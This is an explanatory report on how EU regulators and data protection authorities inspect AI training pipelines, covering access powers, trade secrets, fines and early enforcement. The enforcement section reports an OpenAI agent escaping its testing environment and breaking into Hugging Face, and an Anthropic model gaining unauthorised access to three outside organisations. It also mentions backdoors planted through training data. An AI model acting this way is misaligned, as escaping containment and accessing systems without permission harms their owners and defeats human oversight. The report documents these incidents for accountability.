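# How regulators inspect AI training pipelines, on site and remotely, and what they must keep secret and delete

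## What is a training pipeline, and what does a regulator look for in it?

A training pipeline is the series of steps that produces an AI model. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, developers collect text from the web and from licensed sources, filter it, label some of it, train a model on it, adjust the model's behaviour, and then test and release the model. The product is a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Every step also leaves behind other material, such as source lists, code, logs and instructions to the people who label data. An outsider can use this material to work out how the developer made the model and whether the developer's account is true.

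Regulators can now demand to see training pipelines. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act. The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, from AI systems, which are products or services that run on one or more models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models and of certain AI systems. National market surveillance authorities check other systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office its power to inspect systems. The European Union's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the working rules for testing models. Data protection authorities already had authority over the same material, since training data usually contains information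 about people.

### What each step leaves behind

Companies keep most commercial pipelines secret, so the well-described ones tend to come from research groups that publish nearly everything. Two of the fullest accounts describe Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities.

A pipeline starts with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, or with a licence to someone's archive. Website owners can turn crawlers away through a file named robots.txt, and a copyright inspector will want to know whether the developer obeyed it. For *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) took the million English and the million non-English web domains that supplied the most text and read each one's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. They then deleted the pages of every owner who had refused AI crawlers by that date, including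 pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens (words or pieces of words) and 4% of the multilingual ones. They treated pages as usable where they found no robots.txt, and they do not seem to have checked domains further down the ranking. Their approach is stricter than common practice, but it still leaves gaps that a reader would not expect from the phrase "we respect opt-outs". To find such gaps, an inspector needs the source list, the crawl dates and the saved robots.txt files. The inspector can also check the source list for pirated books or sites known to carry illegal material.

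Developers then filter the data. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on small models that run on the user's own device, reports that the developers removed exact copies of documents, then near-copies, and lost 11.6% of their tokens. They dropped documents shorter than 50 words or longer than 100,000. Finally, they deleted any document that shared a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens (a 13-gram) with a question from the tests they planned to use, which removed another 2.3 million documents. These steps matter to a regulator because duplicated text makes a model more likely to memorise and repeat its training data, which is a privacy problem if the text is somebody's address and a copyright problem if it is a novel. Leftover test questions also inflate the scores that the developer reports.

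Personal data and abusive content get their own filters. The Apertus team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with neutral markers. This kind of search can't reliably find names or medical histories, which follow no such pattern. The team also didn't apply it to mathematics and code, where it produced too many false hits. To filter toxic content, the team used a classifier, a small model that sorts documents, and removed the worst-scoring 5% in each of nine languages, regardless of how toxic each language's web pages were overall. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it removed personal data and filtered toxic content when the dataset still holds a fair amount of each. To find out how much, an inspector needs the filter code, its thresholds, and samples of what it let through and what it rejected.

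Labelling means attaching judgments to data, such as whether a comment is abusive or which of two answers is better. It produces two records, the labels and the instructions that the labellers followed. An inspector who suspects bias would start with these, because one rule in the instructions affects everything that a classifier later sorts. For example, the Apertus team used data scored for five kinds of harm for its toxicity classifier. Toxic examples were scarce, so the team counted any example with a total score above zero as toxic.

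The labeller is often another model. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes an example involving SmolLM3, a small model published by Hugging Face. SmolLM3's developers trained it partly on a mathematics dataset. A classifier had selected the pages in that dataset after learning from quality scores produced by Meta's Llama 3. SmolLM3's documentation page does not name Llama as a source. Llama's licence forbids using its output to improve other language models, though whether that covers scores used to train a filter is an open legal question.

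In pre-training, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then trained on 100 billion tokens of more selective material, strong in mathematics and code, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens that included very long documents. For the larger of the two model sizes, the three stages took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 specialised chips. The team published its data pool, some 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, and separately its data mixture, the roughly 6 trillion tokens it trained on, in which some documents may repeat. An inspector who receives only the pool does not know what went into the model. The mixture can also change during a run. The larger Apertus model was trained on five successive mixtures and the smaller one on four, so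 a single mixture would not correctly describe the training data of either.

Pre-training also produces run logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. An inspector can use the logs to compare the computing power a developer declared with the amount it used. The inspector can also use a series of checkpoints to narrow down when a model picked up a behaviour, and so which data to examine.

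Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers, tune it further on pairs of better and worse answers, and apply reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores its attempts. This stage shapes much of what users notice, including which requests the model refuses, so a regulator interested in safety would ask for the example answers, the preference pairs and the scoring rules. The training scripts are also useful because they can contain details that a paper leaves out. The Olmo 3 paper describes its preference data in general terms, but Adhikesaven and colleagues learned from file names in a training script that some of the pairs came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

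Testing leaves behind test sets, scores and, for riskier models, reports from people who tried to make the model misbehave. Scores can mislead even when nobody has copied the test answers into the training data. For example, some of Olmo 3's training prompts set constraints on the answer. The developers took some of those constraints from IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, and then reported results on IFEval.

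When a provider releases a model, it must give the regulator a written account. For a general-purpose model, the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires the provider to state where the data came from, how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, how many data points there were, how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias, and how much computing the training took. Providers of models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to do harm on a large scale, must also include their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing. A regulator can start from this account and check it against the artefacts.

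The file may well be incomplete even if nobody has lied. Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a software agent that reads papers, documentation pages and code to map which models and datasets went into a release. Across four unusually open releases, it found 1,060 links that a second language model could confirm from the cited evidence. By a broader count, at least three quarters of the links in each release led outside the developer's organisation. The developers hadn't known about some of the links. The agent read only public material, so the true number is probably higher. For a closed commercial model, nobody outside the developer can determine the number.

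Companies that publish only a model's weights disclose far less. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists what is often missing from such releases: the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline, the training order, the logs, the intermediate checkpoints and the sources the developer rejected.

Even a complete file does not prove how a model was trained. Computers round off after each addition, and different chips add in different orders, so two runs of the same recipe end in slightly different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an outsider therefore cannot repeat a run to confirm that nobody slipped in extra data, and that a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by some trigger. To solve this, they trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters (small by current standards) so that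 anyone can replay any training step and get exactly the same result. This works because they fixed the order of every calculation before training began, which a regulator who arrives afterwards cannot do.

### Regulators, auditors and four tools

People use the word "audit" for almost any outside look at an AI system. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, observe that discussions go wrong because people assume different things, such as whether an audit includes the training data. They distinguish statutory audits, which a law requires, from voluntary ones. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by who engages them. Internal auditors work for the company, while external auditors work under a contract with it that sets the audit's scope. Third-party auditors, who include regulators, journalists and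 non-profit groups, neither work for the company nor have a contract with it.

The main distinction between people who inspect training pipelines is whether they have legal powers. If a company refuses to hand over its training logs, a private auditor can record the refusal or resign, while a regulator with the right powers can fine the company. Private specialists can also have public authority behind their requests, because the European Commission can appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf.

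Regulators themselves have several tools, which are easy to confuse. The AI Act provides for four:

| Tool | Applies to | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | General-purpose models and AI systems | Documents and answers that the company puts together |
| Evaluation | General-purpose models | The model, to test for themselves |
| Remote inspection | Certain AI systems | Data and records over a connection, without a visit |
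| On-site inspection | Certain AI systems | Entry to the premises, records, copies, and staff to question |

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, *Article 91* covers requests to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission states what it wants, why, and by when, along with the fines for a misleading answer. The weakness of these requests is that the company does the collecting, so officials see only what it found and chose to send.

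Under *Article 92* the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, which can involve much more than typing questions into a chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, allows the Commission to ask for access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This may include everything that the provider's own employees can reach, and the regulation does not limit access to that.

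On-site and remote inspections both fall under *Article 75a* of the EU AI Act, which concerns AI systems. A remote inspection examines a company's data and records, whereas an evaluation tests a model, though both may run over a connection. *Article 74* gives national authorities a related power to access the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk systems (those the Act regulates most strictly), remotely where appropriate.

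### Access, secrets and copies

How much an inspector can learn depends on the kind of access they have, and the usual terms for these kinds come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access is full access, which lets auditors see the weights and the internal values the model computes while handling an input, and train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. The broadest form lets auditors run any analysis on the model but not copy the weights. Casper and colleagues add their own category, "outside-the-box" access, for everything around the model: source code, documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results.

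Most pipeline artefacts fall into that last category. Someone who had only the weights could study the model for months and still have to guess which websites its training data came from.

Companies resist this access partly to protect trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Filter thresholds, data mixtures and model weights can all qualify. Cen and Alur write that any audit has to balance the protection of trade secrets with security, privacy and the auditor's limited budget and expertise.

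Weights are hard to share because anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, train its safeguards out of it and pass it on, and the company cannot take the copy back. Datasets are hard to share because they contain other people's data. A company may choose to show an inspector its own secrets, but it cannot waive the privacy of the people whose messages were collected in a web crawl. A regulator that copies the dataset becomes one more organisation that holds those messages and has to guard them.

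Suppose a provider states that it deleted the pages of every publisher who opted out. To check, a regulator needs the source list, the filter code and probably a good part of the data, and each addition makes a leak more damaging. Under Article 75a, officials may take copies and may order the company to keep data it would otherwise erase, although the Act limits the use of what they collect to its own purposes. The regulator can still hold those copies after the case ends, and it has a reason to keep them, because a company that it fines may go to court. The company has every reason to want the copies deleted, but it cannot see what is on the regulator's servers.

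## What may inspectors do under the EU AI Act?

Under the AI Act, what officials may access depends on whether they are investigating a general-purpose model or an AI system, such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. Only the rules for systems let them enter a company's offices. Each set of rules has its own conditions and penalties. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model is subject to both sets, and officials have wider powers over the chatbot than over the model inside it.

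### General-purpose models

Since 2025, the AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as a first tool of choice, with the Office's formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough.

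The mildest formal power is the request for information under Article 91. The European Commission can ask for the documentation that a provider must keep anyway and for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The documentation required by Annex XI describes how a developer cleaned its data, but it need not include the filter code or samples of what the filter rejected. The Commission can ask for those too if it can explain why it needs them. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider stays responsible for anything they leave out or get wrong.

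Article 92 adds the power to test the model. The Office may do this to check compliance when the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, so it has to ask for documents first. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after the scientific panel has sent a formal warning, called a qualified alert. In this second case the Office can go straight to testing, but only for models with systemic risk. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent. Before asking for access, the Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards. This would help officials ask for the right things, but it would also give the company early warning.

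Under the European Commission's implementing regulation on evaluations, a Commission decision demanding access has to specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit, and it may set minimum speeds. Speed matters because an evaluator with 100,000 test prompts and a connection capped at three a minute would need more than three weeks to run them all. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously hampers the evaluation, and the Commission can have the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

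Besides access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, the regulation lists three types of access. The shallowest is through an application programming interface (API), which ordinary customers' software uses to connect to a model. Another is "internal access", which the regulation does not define. The last is access to inspect and modify the state of the system during an interaction. This wording seems loose enough to cover both reading the hidden instructions that a company puts before each conversation and changing the model's internal values while it answers.

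The regulation's benchmark is the access that a provider's own employees have. This is useful because developers often keep versions of a model without the safeguards in the customer version, and an evaluator who saw only the customer version could not tell what the safeguards were preventing. A company will also find it hard to argue that some form of access is technically impossible when its engineers use it every day. The access the Commission requests must still be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation, so a provider could object that a test of political bias, for example, does not require the weights.

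When the Commission appoints outside experts to run the tests, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the provider, and whether they have had contracts with that provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Allowing such contracts may be unavoidable, since many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. A provider that doubts an expert's independence can send the Commission its reasons.

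The Commission can use its powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent situations, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

Article 91, Article 92 and the implementing regulation do not let officials enter a building. Article 92 and the list of access types also do not mention training data. The list does include the infrastructure that hosts the model, but a developer may host the model in one data centre, have trained it in another, and keep the dataset in a third.

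The Commission could still argue for access to the data, because the regulation treats employees' access as a benchmark and some of a developer's employees can open its datasets. A provider could reply that the benchmark concerns access to the model, that a dataset is not part of a model, and that the legislators named datasets elsewhere in the Act when they wanted officials to have them. The provider probably has the better argument under Article 92. It would find a request under Article 91 harder to resist, because "any additional information" could easily include a source list or a sample of the data. An official checking whether a developer respected publishers' opt-outs would therefore do better to ask for records than for the model, but would then have to rely on what the company sends.

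### AI systems

National authorities supervise most AI systems, and they get many of their powers from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on checking products such as toys and machinery. The regulation lets them make unannounced visits and physically check products. It also lets them obtain samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. Article 74(5) of the AI Act allows authorities to use both powers remotely.

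Authorities have broader powers over high-risk systems. Under Article 74(12), in the European Commission's text, they get full access to the provider's documentation and datasets, but only to what is relevant and necessary for their tasks. The datasets include validation data, which developers use to compare versions of a model during development.

Authorities may see a high-risk system's source code only as a last resort. Under Article 74(13), an authority must give reasons for its request and need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. An official who suspects that a CV filter discriminates against women would therefore first examine the training examples and run test applications through the filter, and request the code only if that left the question open.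 For general-purpose models, Article 92 allows access to source code from the start but doesn't mention datasets, probably because many of the high-risk rules concern data quality, while the rules for the most advanced models concern what a model can do.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, rewrote Article 75 to make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or another company in its group, made both. The Office therefore supervises a developer's own chatbot, but a national authority supervises a CV filter that a recruitment firm builds on the developer's model. This rule has exceptions, mostly where a specialised authority already exists. They include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure, and in certain uses by banks, police and courts.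 The Office also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a national authority, plus those in the new Article 75a. It can ask for information, datasets or source code by "simple request" or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, it can be fined for a wrong or misleading answer. A formal decision requires the company to answer, and the company can then also be fined for an incomplete answer, but it can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Office can also order a company to provide access to its systems and explain them, and to retain data.

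The Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can open a formal investigation. It can use its other powers earlier, on its own initiative or after a complaint. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to step in, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will. A company under investigation can offer commitments. If the Office accepts them, they become binding and the case ends, although the Office can reopen it if the company breaches the commitments or is found to have supplied misleading information.

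### The powers in an inspection

Before a remote or on-site inspection under Article 75a(4), the AI Office must inform the national authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based. It does not have to tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation, the fines the company risks or its right to go to court until it conducts the inspection. Because the paragraph builds on the 2019 power to make unannounced visits, a company may not learn of an on-site inspection until officials arrive.

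The officials may enter the company's business premises, land or property. They may examine books, data and other relevant material in any medium, which would cover a source list on a laptop or a binder of instructions for labellers. They may take copies or extracts in any form. They may also ask staff and representatives to explain facts or documents, orally or in writing, and record the answers. These explanations can be very useful for inspecting training pipelines, because the engineer who chose a filter's threshold may be the only person who knows the reason for it.

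Officials may also seal premises, books and records for as long as the inspection requires. The drafters seem to have had paper records in mind. Sealing an office does little to stop colleagues elsewhere from editing a shared folder, so the order to retain data is probably more useful for cloud storage.

If somebody obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help and can bring in the police. Some countries require a judge's permission for a search, which the AI Office must then apply for. It may also apply as a precaution before anyone has objected. The judge checks only that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the Office suspects a breach, how serious the suspected breach is and how the company is involved. The judge can't ask for the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection was necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on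 whether the decision to inspect was lawful. In practice, having to answer the judge's questions may restrain the Office more than the Act's own threshold, which allows "all necessary" inspections without explicitly requiring a suspicion.

The Office can appoint external experts and auditors to assist it. It can also ask a national authority to carry out the inspection on its behalf, whose officials then act under their own country's law.

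The AI Office might be able to use an inspection of a chatbot to collect evidence about the model inside it. Work on the two involves the same staff and files, and often the same offices. Article 75a lets the Office use what it collects for any purpose of the AI Act, which includes the rules for general-purpose models. But the article grants inspections for the supervision of systems, so a visit whose real target was the model would be open to challenge. Using the evidence would be easiest to defend if officials had a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot and found something about the model while doing so.

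### Training clusters outside the EU

The right of entry covers only premises "located in the Union". Many of the largest developers are American or Chinese and do much of their training outside the Union. If a company has its headquarters in San Francisco, a sales and legal office in Dublin and its training cluster in Texas, officials have the right to enter only the Dublin office, where they will find contracts, compliance files and perhaps a few engineers.

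Inspectors might try to read files stored in Texas from the company's Dublin office. The Act lets them examine data in any medium and does not mention the server's location, so the AI Office could reasonably argue that they may examine anything an employee in Dublin can open. The company could easily prevent such access by giving nobody in Dublin permission to open the training logs.

Remote inspection is more promising because the paragraph sets a geographical limit on entry but not on remote inspections. The Office can also order the company to provide access to its systems. Both methods require the company to open the connection. If it refuses, the Office can only impose fines and restrict the product's sale in the EU. That is a serious threat to a company with large European revenue, but a much weaker one to a developer that earns little in Europe or releases its weights for anyone to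 download.

It is unclear whether Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect an EU data centre that the company under investigation rents from a cloud provider, because the article refers to the premises "of the operator concerned". The 2019 regulation helps the Office a little, because it covers premises that a company uses for its business. But the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 bar the Office from using a general power to get round the limits of a specific one.

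### Fines and dates

The fines for refusal also differ between the tracks. For general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For the AI Office's cases against systems, Regulation 2026/1744 applies the fines in Article 99 of the European Union's original AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024).

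| | General-purpose models | AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3%; for a prohibited practice, €35 million or 7% |
| Refusing access or an inspection | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading answers | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Daily penalties | None in the Act | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

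The figures are maximums, and large companies face the higher of each pair. In cases about systems, small and medium-sized companies face the lower.

The AI Office can use the daily penalties to compel cooperation from a company that refuses an inspection, ignores a formal request or gives inspectors incomplete answers. The penalties run for as long as the refusal lasts. The wording is clumsy, but it most naturally means 5% of average daily turnover for each day. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day. For a company of any size, the total would pass the 3% maximum fine after 219 days. Providers of general-purpose models do not seem to face these penalties. The Commission's implementing regulation mentions periodic penalties in its rules on time limits, but Article 101 of the Act, which sets the fines for these providers, does not provide for any.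 A provider can pay 3% of its turnover instead of opening up its model, although the Commission can still order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Enforcement also began that day for the prohibited practices and for new transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

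Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their developers significantly change the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

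This delay also affects inspections, because it covers the section of the Act that defines which systems count as high-risk. The right to training datasets in Article 74(12) applies only to high-risk systems, so the one provision that names training data has little or nothing to apply to until December 2027. The same is true of the right to source code in Article 74(13), which authorities can use only when checking requirements that do not yet apply.

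Inspectors can still get training data through Article 75a, which covers "data" in general, if they have a rule to enforce. Since 2 December 2026, one such rule has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a provider did not intend its system to generate such material, the prohibition applies only if the system's design, training or other features make that output foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals give data cleaning as an example of a safeguard. Officials investigating an image generator would therefore have good reason to ask which pictures it was trained on and what the developer had filtered out.

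### Enforcement so far

Up to now the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies, so the figure of more than 30 rests on Borak's reporting.

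The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is confusing. A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from others and requires the provider of a general-purpose model to supply what the Commission asks for. A provider that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a risk.

Two incidents over the summer made the questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *EU droht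 KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Relying on that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Five days earlier, she had told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

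By late November the Commission had gone on to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern testing and security. Of the topics known so far, only copyright directly concerns how companies collect training data.

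No evaluation under Article 92 or inspection under Article 75a had become public by then. An open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes in the same issue urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, so its writers probably knew of no evaluation. The lack of public reports is still only weak evidence that none had taken place. The AI Office must publish its decisions about non-compliance and binding commitments in cases about systems, but the Act does not require it to announce that it has started testing a model or visited an office.

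The AI Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published before the powers took effect, cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement and co-wrote the open letter, so it is not neutral, but inspecting even a few large pipelines would take many skilled people. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces that the Office has added a lead scientific adviser, who will support model testing, and a secure channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who reports that a company's data file is false could save the Office months of working out what to request.

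### Does the Act cover models used only inside a company?

The October requests ran into a dispute over whether the Act applies at all. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. In the Act's original text, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a strict reading, a company could train a very capable model and use it to write the company's code for a year without having to give the AI Office access until the model went on sale.

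The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an agent that escapes by accident and breaks into another company's servers.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks from developing a model as well as from selling and using it. A provider that learns that a model still in development will count as one of the most advanced must also tell the Commission, so at least one duty starts before release. Euractiv had earlier reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. This also helps the Commission's argument, though a cautious company might notify the EU without accepting that it had to.

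Internal use falls somewhere between testing and release. Recital 97 of the Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding, suggests that a model does not count as being on the market if a company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But a developer that uses an unreleased model to filter the training data for its next commercial model might have to explain why that work is not essential to the product.

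Much depends on which models the companies were running in the incidents. The exemption for work before release would do little to help a developer that was already selling the same model in the EU. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not comment on which versions are available there.

The dispute mainly affects when inspectors can examine a model. Nearly all of a training pipeline runs before release, but once a model is on the market, its provider must document how it trained the model, and the AI Office can ask about any part of that training. Under the strict reading, officials could not inspect models that are still in development or that a company never sells. A provider that relied on this reading could refuse access to such a model. The Commission would then have to impose a fine, and the provider could take the question to the Court of Justice.

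## What powers do data protection authorities and regulators outside the EU have?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies as soon as somebody collects or uses personal data, and it has no exemption for unreleased models. For a language model, collection usually begins when the crawler downloads its first web pages. A data protection authority can therefore investigate an unreleased model, provided the developer falls within the GDPR's territorial scope and the investigation concerns personal data.

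Outside the EU, regulators in the UK, China and South Korea can also enter a developer's offices. American regulators mostly have to ask for documents or get a warrant. Of these authorities, only the Chinese police have reported a nationwide round of inspections that covered training data.

### The GDPR

Article 58(1) of the GDPR gives every data protection authority in the EU the same investigative powers. An authority can order a company to supply information, carry out an audit, and access all the personal data and other information it needs for its work. It can also get access to premises, including "any data processing equipment and means". That wording would cover the servers that hold a web crawl, and probably the machines that train a model on it. The article does not mention remote inspection, but it also does not say where access to data must happen, so an authority could reasonably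 ask for a login instead of visiting.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets both figures lower for the same refusal.

Article 58 also gives officials a clearer power to enter rented data centres than the AI Act does. It covers the premises of controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and of processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf. A cloud company that stores a developer's training data is normally a processor, so an authority can ask to enter its data centre. The AI Act refers to the premises "of the operator concerned", which may not include the cloud company's data centre. But each data protection authority can use its powers only in its own country, so Article 58 doesn't let it enter a data centre in Texas either.

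National law sets the procedure for entry, and some countries require a judge's permission. In Ireland, an authorised officer can normally enter business premises without a warrant, but needs a warrant or the occupier's consent to enter a home. Belgian inspectors can visit a company, copy data from its computer systems, and seal or seize equipment.

Data protection authorities' powers are restricted to personal data, but nearly every web crawl contains some. An authority can ask whether a filter removed bank account numbers, how the developer chose the filter's threshold, and what the filter missed. It would struggle to justify asking whether the developer copied novels without permission.

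Authorities may also have grounds to examine a model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely somebody is to extract personal data from it, on purpose or by accident. A developer that claims its model is anonymous must be able to support that claim, and an authority that doubts it has a reason to test the model.

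According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), the Belgian authority's Inspection Service investigated a smartphone app that lets people converse with an AI, and the authority published its findings on 29 May 2026. Its concerns included the sensitive details that people typed into the app, how long companies stored them, the reuse of personal data to retrain models, and the sharing of data with outside suppliers. Investigators would struggle to detect retraining by using the app, because users cannot see whether their conversations have become training data.

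### Ireland's voluntary supervision

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most GDPR cases against them. The DPC does much of its AI work through talks with companies. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, covers that work from 2021 to 2025 and describes it as "voluntary" and separate from formal inquiries. The DPC aims to influence a product's design before the company starts processing personal data, and to find serious risks before the product reaches the European market.

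The DPC reports that its AI work increased significantly over the five years, partly because of generative AI. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* reports figures that Cathal Ryan, the deputy commissioner responsible for supervision, gave at a conference in May. AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagement with the organisations it supervises, and generative AI for 79% of that, or about a fifth of all engagement. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* counts 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects in 2025, 498 of them with multinational technology companies. The DPC started 57% and companies started 43%.

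These numbers are counts of discussions, which have the same weakness as the AI Office's requests for information, because the company chooses what officials see. But talks before launch have a practical advantage. A developer can drop a source from the dataset before training by changing a list, while removing it afterwards may mean training the model again.

The DPC can also take the tougher step of going to court. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August that year, and the DPC ended the case after X made the commitment permanent. The application produced this result within weeks, without a search of X's offices. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on public posts.

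### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data Protection Act 2018 adds detailed powers for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), now also called the Information Commission. The ICO can send an information notice to obtain written answers and documents, or use an assessment notice under section 146 of the Act to inspect for itself.

An assessment notice can require an organisation to let officials into specified premises, direct them to documents and equipment, and help them view information on its computers. Officials can also ask for copies and explanations, interview staff, and watch the organisation process personal data. For a training pipeline, an official could choose a sample of web pages and watch the developer's filter sort them, which would show more than a written description of the filter.

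Organisations normally get time to appeal before they have to comply with a notice from the ICO. The ICO can shorten this period to seven days in urgent cases, and it can demand immediate access to business premises if it reasonably suspects a breach. An organisation that ignores a notice risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The ICO can also ask a judge for a search warrant. After a notice arrives, anyone who destroys or falsifies material to keep it from the ICO commits a crime.

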